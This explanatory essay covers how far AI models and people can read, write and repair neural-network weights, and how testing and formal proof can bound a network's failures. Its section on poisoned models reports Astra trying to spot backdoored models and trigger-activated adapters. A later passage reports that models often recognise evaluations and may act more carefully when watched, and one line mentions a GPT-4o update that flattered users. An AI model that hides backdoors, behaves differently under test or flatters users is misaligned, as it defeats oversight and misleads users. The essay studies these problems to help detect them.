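Astra first wrote four pairs of texts to contrast looping with ordinary reasoning, according to Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. It measured which weights contributed to the looping, then weakened them and tested the result. The Russian news report *«Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей»* (2026) places the cause in layers 15 and 19, whose MLPs wrote a direction associated with repetition into the residual stream. The usual way to take a direction out of weights is

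w′ = w − α(d·w)d

where d is the direction, with length 1, and w is the list of weights through which one neuron writes to the residual stream. If d is (1, 0), w is (0.6, 0.8) and α is 1, the new weights are (0, 0.8), and the neuron no longer writes anything along d. Unlike steering, this is a lasting change to the weights.

Astra's edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%, and the score rose by about 40 percentage points to 48.1%. The model also improved from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 21.0% to 62.3% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

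The edit removed an obstacle without adding mathematical skill. Astra tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, and raised its MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Gemma's mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from a single local fault that editing could remove.

Maier regards the Qwen repair as a real result with important limits. Qwen's documentation warns that the settings the researchers used to pick tokens can cause loops, and nobody compared the edit with changing those settings. Another commentator, Curtis Pyke, found that the gain shrinks sharply under different settings. Astra also had only one attempt at each budget of forward passes. With 25 passes, it raised MATH-500 only to 14.1%, and the IFEval score was lower than with 10. The successful session took about 20 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк. However,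 the researchers released complete logs, and an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used them to rebuild the edited model and re-ran the evaluation.

Goedecke argues that a competent human researcher could have found the same patch by the same steps. This is a good objection to calling Astra superhuman, but a repair that a person could also have made is even stronger evidence against the claim that networks cannot be repaired. The patch doesn't show how often such repairs succeed, though. In *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark that limits how much a model may compute and edit, language models could write working control networks from scratch but lacked the precision to patch faults or compress large language models without "catastrophic collateral damage".

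### Networks written from a plan

The results on writing a network were easier to reproduce than those on repairing one. Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, repeated the video-game experiments in a three-day sprint that began the day after the MIT post appeared. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball at bricks. Astra had to write all 20,486 weights of a network that plays a miniature version, in one reply and without running anything. Its three attempts scored 514, 550 and 307, against 517 in the original experiment. Its networks for another game, Seaquest, averaged 26 points, about half the original score. Two other people also reported reproducing the MIT results.

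The team asked Astra for networks that play Breakout mirrored or upside down, to check that it was not reproducing a network from its training data. These networks scored 515 on average. The network for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on the same versions, so Astra must have worked from the altered rules.

The MIT researchers compared their written network with one of the same architecture that they trained by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps. The trained network scored only 25, but it was probably a weak baseline. Another group reached about 679 on this game with a well-tuned version of the same training method, although they may have scored it differently.

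The written networks look very different from trained ones. Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in the original Breakout network are nonzero, and it uses only six of the 32 neurons in its first layer. Two of these neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks. Many of its weights are in the hundreds, so even a small difference in the input switches a neuron fully on or off. A trained network for the same game uses nearly all its weights, and half of them are smaller than about 0.08.

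This suggested that Astra had designed a program and then translated it into weights, so Goworek and colleagues tried to translate the weights back. They gave a written Breakout network separately to Astra and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The models could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Each wrote a Python program within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Three weaker written networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1, were also translated back into code exactly, including their flaws.

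The order in which these abilities appeared supports the same explanation. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could already write a Breakout program in Python that scored 580, but its networks scored about 31. What Astra added was the ability to translate a program into weights. A tool called Tracr had done this mechanically since 2023, but only for programs written in a special language. Every model Goworek and colleagues tested still scored higher with a program than with a network.

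In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 5.5 set a network's weights through code and revise them after receiving a score for each attempt. The rules forbade training. The model wrote transformers for 13 tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, and all 26 runs ended with perfect scores on new examples. The network for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly replaces the pair with their difference and the smaller number. For example, 12 and 18 become 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, then 0 and 6, which gives the answer 6. The network reuses the same three neurons for every step. For each task, a fresh session rebuilt a network with a perfect score from a description of at most 200 words.

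Nobody has such a description for much of what people want networks to do. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a classifier for handwritten digits without seeing any images. Its networks looked for strokes, loops and patches of ink, and were right 49.6% of the time on average. A much simpler method, comparing each image with the average picture of each digit, gets 82%. A network of the same architecture trained on 60,000 images gets 97%. Mehta and colleagues had the same difficulty with language. To judge whether a review is positive, Opus wrote 1,515 word patterns and a crude rule for words like "not", which worked respectably. But its networks for recognising paraphrases did worse than always giving the most common answer.

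Training earns its place on tasks like these, because it can use regularities that nobody knows how to write down.

### Reading networks that nobody planned

The evidence that models can read trained networks, which have no underlying plan to recover, is much thinner. In the replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 named the right game for every trained game-playing network, and fell to chance when Goworek and colleagues shuffled the weights. But these networks take squares on a ten-by-ten grid as input, and the prompt labels each set of squares with its role, such as "agent" or "obstacles". Goedecke showed that a few lines of Python turn the first layer's weights into a map of the squares that matter for each role. The map for Breakout shows the paddle as a row along the bottom, and the one for Pac-Man clearly shows the maze.

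Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three other games to find out what the models were missing. In one, the player walks to moles that pop up from nine holes and hits them by choosing "do nothing". Astra identified the holes and named the game (Whac-A-Mole) every time, but described the player as collecting a mole by stepping on it. In another, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra described the movement well, but always missed that the ship was firing and called the game Frogger. It was much better at identifying where things were than what the actions did.

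Familiar examples can also make a model seem better at reading weights than it is. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Opus recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures of animals and vehicles. But it also named CIFAR-10 for three networks trained on photographs of fast food, and it mistook a highly accurate classifier of satellite images for one of animal photos. When Ahmed changed the order of the CIFAR-10 outputs, Opus still separated the vehicle outputs from the animal outputs, but it labelled them in the usual order, which was now wrong. Its arithmetic on the outer layers was accurate, but it appeared to supply the meaning from memory. Ahmed did not test Astra, and most of the results come from single runs.

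The MIT post provides the best counterexample. In three small trained text models, Astra identified the attention heads that copy earlier text, and its list exactly matched the heads found by measurement. It used Python to multiply weight matrices together, a method that human researchers had already published. So people and models can read some of a trained network's mechanisms directly from its weights when they know what to look for and have a formula that detects it.

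### Looking for a poisoned model

An operator who downloads a model might want to check its weights for a hidden behaviour before running it. Goworek and colleagues tested this with two language models of 190 million parameters, one clean and one trained to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra could read the weights as text but could not run any code. When the harmful examples had been mixed in throughout training, it picked out the poisoned model in all ten runs. When they appeared only in extra training at the end, it was right in seven of ten, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six.

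Astra never found the keyword or described the attack. In the ten successful runs, it pointed to some rare tokens whose weights had changed in only one of the two models, and took them for the trigger. The researchers think these changes were traces of the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. Astra had been told that exactly one of the models was poisoned. An operator who downloads a single model usually has neither that information nor a clean version to compare it with.

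The team also tried adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how an existing model behaves. Astra was given two adapters, one malicious and one that only changed the model's tone, and had to pick the malicious one. It succeeded in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do that well in about one of every hundred sets of 32. When the malicious adapter acted only after a trigger, Astra did no better than chance. Across 64 attempts it never identified the trigger or the behaviour.

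Other researchers train networks to read weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this field. According to Atkinson's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (2024), much of the earlier work aimed to recover a network's training hyperparameters or predict its performance. More recent systems, called weight oracles, are language models fine-tuned to answer questions about raw weights. Ahmed reports that they have predicted the outputs of small transformers with up to 99% accuracy, with ordinary code doing part of the arithmetic.

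Weight oracles are hard to train for broader questions because nobody has a stock of fully explained networks for them to learn from, according to notes on the subject at iter.ca. The notes suggest instead training many networks to follow known flow charts and having the oracle recover the charts. That would supply correct answers to learn from, but the resulting oracle might work only on networks trained to follow a chart.

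### Short theories and large models

The written Breakout network also counts against Worden's view of weights, because two models reduced its 20,486 numbers to a short program without running the network. But the theory behind this network existed before its weights did, so this example cannot show that trained networks also have a theory.

The Qwen repair is better evidence on that question because nobody planned Qwen's loops. It is also stronger evidence than the Dallas experiment against the strong version of the argument, because Astra both traced a real fault and removed most of it from the weights. Gemma's errors are the harder kind. An operator who sees a low test score can't tell which kind she has until someone has searched for a local fault and either found one or given up.

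All of these networks are small compared with a model that has a trillion parameters. Qwen3.5-0.8B is 1,250 times smaller, the network that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed is about 15,000 times smaller, and the Breakout network is about 50 million times smaller. In Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, thinks Astra probably acquired these abilities only because its training included earlier experiments by people. If so, models may mostly repeat what human researchers already know how to do. Even that could be useful, as Goworek and colleagues point out, because interpretability tools now produce far more features and word lists than anyone has time to read.

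## Measuring error: what testing a whole network can show

An operator who cannot read a network's weights can still give it inputs and count the mistakes in its outputs. Boiten accepts that engineers can test the whole system this way, but he thinks such testing "can never represent more than a drop in the ocean". He gives five reasons. Engineers cannot try every input, and the system has no parts they could test separately. They have no meaningful measure of how much of the system a set of tests has covered. They cannot do regression testing after retraining. Finally, many of these systems choose their outputs partly at random, so one correct answer shows only that the system can get the question right.

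The first reason applies to nearly all software. A routine that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. The engineer at the online shop could stop after testing three totals because she had read the code and knew that only the comparison with 50 mattered.

The number of possible inputs matters less than Boiten suggests. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as accurate in a country of 50 million people as in a city of 500,000. Similarly, what tests reveal about a failure rate depends on the number of tests and how the tester chose them, and hardly at all on how many inputs are possible.

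### The failure rate after a clean run

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of its uses, and a tester tries n uses drawn at random. The chance of seeing no failures is

P(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same formula for conventional programs. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

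(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true error rate were higher than 3/n, a run of n tests would finish without an error less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore call 3/n an upper bound with 95% confidence.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at the bound, with 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
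| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 every ten days |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the tests can't show that. One failure in 10,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.047%. Testing is much better at measuring common errors. If a model gets 200 of 10,000 questions wrong, its error rate is probably between 1.7% and 2.3%, which is precise enough for most decisions.

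Three billion trials would take 95 years at one per second, though a thousand copies of the network could finish them in five weeks. Butler and Finelli point out that checking the answers can make a test take much longer than the program needs to run. A person who spent a minute on each answer would need about 5,700 years without a break. A computer could check them faster, but it would have to detect the one wrong answer in a billion.

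Boiten's point about randomness is correct for a single test. If a model gets a particular question wrong 20% of the time, it will pass one test 80% of the time. But it will pass 20 tests in a row only about 1% of the time. If it answered correctly 300 times in a row, that would put its failure rate on that question below about 1%. Repeating a question is worthwhile when that particular answer matters, as with the maximum dose of a common drug. To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester can ask many different questions once each, because the sample then includes the variation in the model's answers as well as in the questions. Switching off random sampling makes the answers more repeatable, but the results may not apply to users who have it switched on.

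### Tests that do not resemble use

The 3/n bound requires the trials to be independent and to resemble actual use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply the same requirements to tests of conventional programs. They add that nobody could use a program's measured reliability in one environment to calculate its reliability in another.

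Suppose 99% of requests to a medical chatbot concern adults, and it handles them all correctly. The other 1% concern infants, and it gets a tenth of those wrong. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, or 100,000 failures in a day with 100 million requests. If the tester leaves infants out, 10,000 tests without a failure will seem to show that the rate is below 0.03%. More tests of the same kind would make the tester more confident in the wrong answer.

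Test scores can also hide differences between networks. The formulas y = x and y = x³ give identical results when x is −1, 0 or 1, but at x = 2 they give 2 and 8. Training examples likewise leave much of a network's behaviour undetermined, so different sets of weights can fit them equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), and found it in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and other fields. Networks that differed only in the random choices made during training scored about the same on ordinary tests, but behaved differently on inputs designed to resemble particular conditions of use.

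In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on questions that swapped subject and object, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2%. BERT is tiny by today's standards, but prompts for recent models can similarly leave requirements unstated. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that models often met these unstated requirements, but that prompts with such gaps were about twice as likely to produce regressions when the model or the wording changed.

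A model may also recognise that it is being tested. If it then behaves more carefully than usual, even a perfectly chosen set of questions will give a misleading failure rate. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and people scored 0.92. The same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, it misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases. Newer models have since replaced both, and neither figure measures how often recognising a test changes a model's answer. But an operator can't assume that a model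 will behave in ordinary use as it does in an artificial test.

The labels used to measure a network's error may also be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong.

### Conventional software has the same limit

Aviation regulators ask for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from critical aircraft systems. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that limit, a system would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

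Butler and Finelli, at NASA, calculated how long engineers would have to test a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With one copy running continuously, they would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. If a system handled only one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy would fall to 1.3 years. Flight-control systems receive ten or more inputs every second, so engineers can't speed up their tests this way. Developers can save time in a similar way when testing chatbots, by running many separate requests at once.

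Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system that, after 40 failures in testing, had run for 22 times as long as the expected wait for the next failure. After 130 failures, it had run for 70 times as long. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so those that remain are harder to find, and removing them makes less difference. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

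Littlewood and Strigini also calculate that if an observer knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000 hours. The observer would need to see about a billion hours of correct operation before expecting a billion more. Anyone who wants that much confidence after a shorter test must already have had good reason to trust the program.

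In conventional engineering, that trust comes partly from the design. Engineers keep the system simple, change a proven design in small steps, prove some properties mathematically, and put safety functions in separate, simple units. They can also point to earlier successes, but these are weaker evidence than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, starting from complete ignorance, a method that has succeeded n times in a row has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding again. By this formula, if a developer's last five models all met a requirement, the next has a 6/7 chance of meeting it, or about 86%.

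Standards bodies have responded to this limit differently. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for civil aircraft set no numerical limit on software errors because no available method could establish one with enough confidence. British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, a level that would take 30,000 trials without a failure to support. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

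Boiten's objection to relying on tests alone therefore also applies to conventional software. But large networks lack most of the other grounds for trusting software. They are not simple, retraining can change every weight, and their safety behaviour is not isolated in a separate unit. An operator can still put a safety mechanism outside the network and judge that mechanism by conventional standards.

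### Counting neurons instead of lines

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that its tests have run. In the shop's delivery function, a £49.99 basket takes one branch and a £50 basket takes the other. Full coverage doesn't prove that a program is correct, but a line that no test has run is an obvious gap in the testing.

A single prompt runs nearly all the code that calculates a network's output. In a model that uses all its parameters for every token, it also uses every weight. Code coverage is therefore close to 100% after one test, so it can't help testers decide what to test next. In 2017 researchers proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen level in at least one test.

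This measure can miss errors, as it does in the network that stores three features in two neurons. Suppose a neuron counts as covered when its activation rises above zero. Feature A alone covers the first neuron and feature B alone covers the second, so two tests give 100% coverage of the shared neurons, and the network passes both. Neither test includes feature C or combines A and B, and the network reads A and B at half their proper strength when they occur together.

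Experiments with larger networks were also discouraging. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated tests to raise neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and a more lopsided mix of predictions. Boiten is right that nobody has found an equivalent of code coverage that works for networks. But testers can still cover the task by listing the kinds of request the network should handle and checking that they have tested each one. For example, a tester who listed patients by age would have noticed that there were no infants.

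### What a proof can cover

Software can prove that a statement about a small network holds for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tried. Boiten is therefore wrong, for small networks, to say that testing the whole system is the only verification available.

The statement consists of a range of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for all of them. For example, suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise, a second outputs −x if x is negative and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two. We want to prove that the result never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest calculation adds the two maximums and gives an upper bound of 2, which is too high to prove the statement. But the two neurons are never positive at the same time. If we treat positive and negative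 values of x separately, one neuron is zero in each case, so the sum never exceeds 1 and the proof succeeds.

The best tools also calculate limits on the neurons' outputs, usually tighter than the ones above. When the limits are too loose, the tools split the problem into cases. With n neurons that could be either on or off, there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, so the work can grow very quickly.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compare 13 tools on a common set of problems. The table gives some results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

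| Network | Parameters | Statement to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice obeys set rules over ranges of flight conditions | 139 proved and 47 disproved, of 186 |
| Safety certificates for small controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Two safety conditions hold in every permitted state | 6 proved and 6 disproved, of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The label is right for every point in a region around a sentence's rewordings | 418 proved and 662 disproved, of 1,080 |
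| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to a picture do not change its label | 123 proved, of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Chosen changes to a picture's pixels do not change its label | 18 proved, of 18 |

The collision-avoidance results are the most impressive in practical terms. Each problem had a time limit of about two minutes, whereas the original researchers took from seconds to days per problem and did not finish them all. A disproof is also useful because the tool supplies an input on which the network breaks the rule.

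The difficulty depends on more than size. The tool proved every statement about VGG-16, the largest network in the benchmark table, but only 62% of those about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. Attention involves more complicated arithmetic than the simple neurons in the example. The benchmark's designers had also removed pictures for which the statements were easy to prove. The VGG-16 proofs cover specific changes to specific pictures, so they don't show how well the network will classify a new photograph.

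The benchmarks included no large language model. The closest were the sentence classifiers, but the proof covers only a small network at the end of the process. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof starts from 30 such numbers. The tool disproved 61% of the statements, even though the classifiers' developers had trained them to resist rewording. Some of the counterexamples it found may be lists of numbers that no actual sentence would produce.

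Making a network easier to verify can make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe image classifiers designed to stay correct when every pixel changes slightly. One network labelled 83.5% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and a tool proved that 66.0% would stay correct under changes of up to 2/255 of a pixel's full range. For a version designed for changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler similarly warned engineers of conventional systems that formal proof is practical only if they design the system for it.

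Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 statements about the vision transformers, while no other tool proved more than 123. The designers had filtered out pictures with known counterexamples, so this benchmark was poorly suited to exposing false proofs, and ACT had made ten errors on other problems. Rounding can also make a proof invalid for the running network if the proof assumes exact arithmetic.

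Faster tools may extend these methods to larger networks, but the methods will still need a statement to prove. "This small change to the picture must not change its label" is easy to express in numbers, but nobody knows how to write "this answer about a patient's symptoms is correct" in a form that a tool could check for every possible patient.

### Testing the parts

The 200 neurons that control subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B have a specific function, and researchers can set their activations and see what happens. The fourth step of the argument, that engineers can test only the whole system because no part of a network has its own function, therefore rests on too strong a premise. But setting those activations isn't yet a unit test, because nobody has specified what the neurons should do with every sentence.

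In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) distinguish a description of the task from a description of how to check the result. "Solve x³ − x = 0" provides both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. A request for the travel time from Venice to Paris provides neither fully. In their example, the user wants to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but the model gives the flight time between the European cities. A tester can't fairly mark that answer right or wrong without knowing what the user meant.

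The lack of a complete specification also affects tests of the whole network, and the remedy is often to narrow the task. Stoica and colleagues mention a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a customer a recent model for $1. Nobody can fully specify good conversation for a sales chatbot, but the rule "never offer a car below the minimum price" is precise enough to test automatically. An operator can also unit-test the ordinary code around the network, such as the part that looks up the price.

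So the step is nearly right in practice. Networks do have parts, but nobody can yet test the parts of a large language model separately and combine the results into a guarantee about the whole.

### Regression testing after an update

Operators can regression-test a neural network by giving the same questions to the old and new versions and listing the ones that only the old version got right. Researchers do this regularly and call such cases negative flips. Boiten's claim that regression testing is impossible is therefore wrong as he states it.

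A model's average score can rise even when an update introduces new errors. Suppose an old model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and its replacement gets 920. The new model may have corrected 70 errors and introduced 50. Most users would call that an improvement, but a customer whose product depends on some of those 50 answers would not. To find the new errors, the operator has to compare the two models' answers question by question.

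Customers who use a model through an interface need such tests because the provider can change the model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, about the same as guessing. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, got better at the task over those three months.

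Developers can reduce regressions, but not rule them out, by training new models to avoid them. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) encourages a new image classifier to imitate the old one, especially on examples the old one got right. *MUSCLE* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models by training a small set of additional weights to keep the new model compatible with the old. It reduced negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2.

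Boiten is right that many new errors will escape the tests. Unlike the shop's engineer, a developer who fine-tunes a network has no reason to assume that the untested cases are safe. If 10,000 randomly chosen requests that worked before the fine-tuning still work, the operator can put the share of such requests that now fail below 0.03%, but can't identify them.

The bound also doesn't hold if the developer has trained on the test questions. Adding all past failures to the training data is a sensible way to correct them, but the network's results on those questions are then weak evidence of how it will do on new ones. Developers therefore need to keep some questions out of training and replace them once they have influenced too many decisions.

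Repairs to conventional software also introduce faults. Littlewood and Strigini report that some large programs reach a point where the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. They add that the only apparent way to gain high confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Retraining a network resets n in the 3/n bound to zero, because the earlier failure-free trials tested different weights. An operator who updates a model every month and wants to show a failure rate below 0.01% needs 30,000 new failure-free trials each month.

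## Choosing the architecture, objective and hyperparameters

People understand the code that trains a network far better than the weights it produces. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Engineers can teach those lines to students, but nobody can explain how the resulting millions of weights distinguish cats from dogs. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the weights may never have a short description, because most of the information in them comes from a complicated world. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, but nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well. They conclude that a network's architecture, loss function and learning rule are more useful than its finished weights to anyone who wants to change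 it.

This explains why developers adjust the architecture, objective and hyperparameters, though Lillicrap and Kording were thinking mainly of building new systems, which is a different task from repairing one fault. A developer can understand every line of the training code and still not know how changing a line will affect an answer about a drug dose.

Operators can judge how useful a lever is for repair by how local its effect is, how well they can predict that effect, and how much effort it takes to try. The one-symbol patch to the online shop's code had a local, predictable effect and took little effort to try.

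| Lever | How local | How predictable | Cost of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Whole network | Running cost exactly, average loss fairly well, single answers hardly at all | Usually a new training run |
| Objective or reward | Everything the objective scores | The direction of the scored quantity, but few side effects | A new run or a further round of training |
| Learning rate and batch size | Whole network | Average loss fairly well, sudden failures poorly | Many small runs, then a large one |
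| Training length | Whole network | Average loss well, with diminishing returns | Proportional to the extra training |

Only a developer has all of these levers, though a host that fine-tunes a model chooses the objective and hyperparameters for that training.

### What the architecture settles

The architecture determines how many operations each token takes and how much memory the weights need. It can also limit the size of the numbers inside the network for every possible input. Many transformers rescale each list of activations so that a typical entry is about 1, but a single entry can still reach √d, where d is the length of the list, or about 90 for 8,192 entries. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes splitting the list into groups and rescaling each separately. With four groups of 2,048, no entry can exceed about 45 at this step, whatever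 the user types. Testing could never guarantee this limit, which restricts the size of the numbers but not what they represent.

Effects on the loss are less certain, though developers can measure them in small experiments. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In this mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains 384 alternative blocks ("experts") and sends each token to only eight of them. The designers found in small runs that adding experts lowered the loss even when the number active stayed the same. They estimated that a design with a sixth as many experts would need 1.69 times as much computation to reach the same loss. Doubling the number of attention heads lowered the loss by only 0.5–1.2% and would have increased the computation needed to run the finished model on very long texts by 83%, so they kept the smaller number.

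Those are sound engineering decisions, based on measurements made before the expensive run began, but an operator can tell little from them about any particular answer. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 versions of BERT with the same architecture, and the versions differed widely on one kind of question.

### Objectives and rewards

The objective is the number that training improves. In ordinary training it is the loss on the next token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, and a program, a person or another model gives each one a score called the reward. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. In its simplest form, the update is

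change in weights = η × (reward − average reward) × (gradient of the log-probability of the answer)

Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance, so training favours guessing. If the developer also subtracts c for each wrong answer, a guess with probability p of being right earns

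p − c(1 − p)

which is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With c = 1, guessing pays when the model is more likely right than wrong. With c = 3, it pays only above 75%.

The developer can therefore predict which way the model's behavior will change, provided the model has some internal measure of its confidence. But the change applies to every subject, and with c = 3, training also discourages answers that would have been right 70% of the time. Rewarding one quality can also damage another, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

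A reward covers only what the scorer can detect. Developers like rewards based on things a program can check, such as a sum, but a program can't check whether advice is wise. For open-ended requests, Kimi K2's developers had the model criticise its own answers against written criteria. This extends reinforcement learning to more tasks, but it also makes the model's mistakes of judgement part of the objective.

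### Learning rate, batch size and training length

The single neuron in the first section shows what the learning rate η does. On its one training example, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 10η. A rate of 0.05 halves the error with each step, and 0.1 removes it in one step. At 0.2, the output alternates between 1.3 and 0.7 forever. At 0.3, the error doubles in size with each step, and the output goes from 1.3 to 0.4 and then to 2.2. After the next step, the sum inside the neuron is negative, so the neuron outputs zero. Its gradient is then also zero, so further training on this example cannot change the neuron.

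More generally, plain gradient descent is stable in a given direction when

η × curvature < 2

where the curvature is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move in that direction. It is 10 in this example. In a large network, the curvature differs between directions and changes during training, so nobody can work out the limit once and for all.

Below that limit, changing the learning rate has fairly little effect on the loss. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports training a 7-billion-parameter model at several learning rates. Between 0.0003 and 0.0012, its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) stayed between 10.0 and 10.2, while the size of its largest activations varied from 2,723 to 3,818. Models with similar losses can therefore differ internally, and a developer who tunes only for loss wouldn't notice.

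The batch size is the amount of text whose gradients the developer averages before each update. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient but fewer updates for the same amount of text. The other effects of batch size are harder to predict. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023) predicts that smaller batches make sudden jumps in the loss less frequent. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025), smaller batches made jumps come earlier. The two studies concern different models and may concern different kinds of jump, so developers have good reason not to carry such a rule from one project to another.

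Longer training usually lowers the loss, though each additional token lowers it by less. It can also expose faults that would not appear in a shorter run. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, trained pairs of models whose losses were almost identical for most of the run. Then the model with the higher learning rate in each pair got steadily worse and never recovered.

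### Predicting a large run from small ones

Nobody can afford to try many settings on the largest models, so developers try them on small ones and extrapolate. A scaling law is a formula fitted to such runs. A common form is

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other values come from the fit. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became. If α is 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters halves the second term and leaves the other two unchanged. Developers use such formulas to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more text. One well-known fit, called Chinchilla, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter.

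Developers can also use a rule to adjust settings for models of different sizes. In the small experiments behind *K2-Horizon*, the best learning rate fell roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of parameters, so a model with four times as many parameters needed about half the rate. The developers followed this rule as they scaled from a model with 0.9 billion parameters and a learning rate of 0.0008 to one that uses about 23 billion parameters per token and a rate of 0.00014.

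Batch size was harder to choose from tests on small models. When they halved the batch in three small models, the training loss fell by 2.7%, 5.1% and 3.4%, but the loss on text kept out of training fell by only 1.1% and 0.4% in two of the models and rose by 0.1% in the third. They still halved the batch for the largest model, a reasonable choice that relied more on judgment than on the test results.

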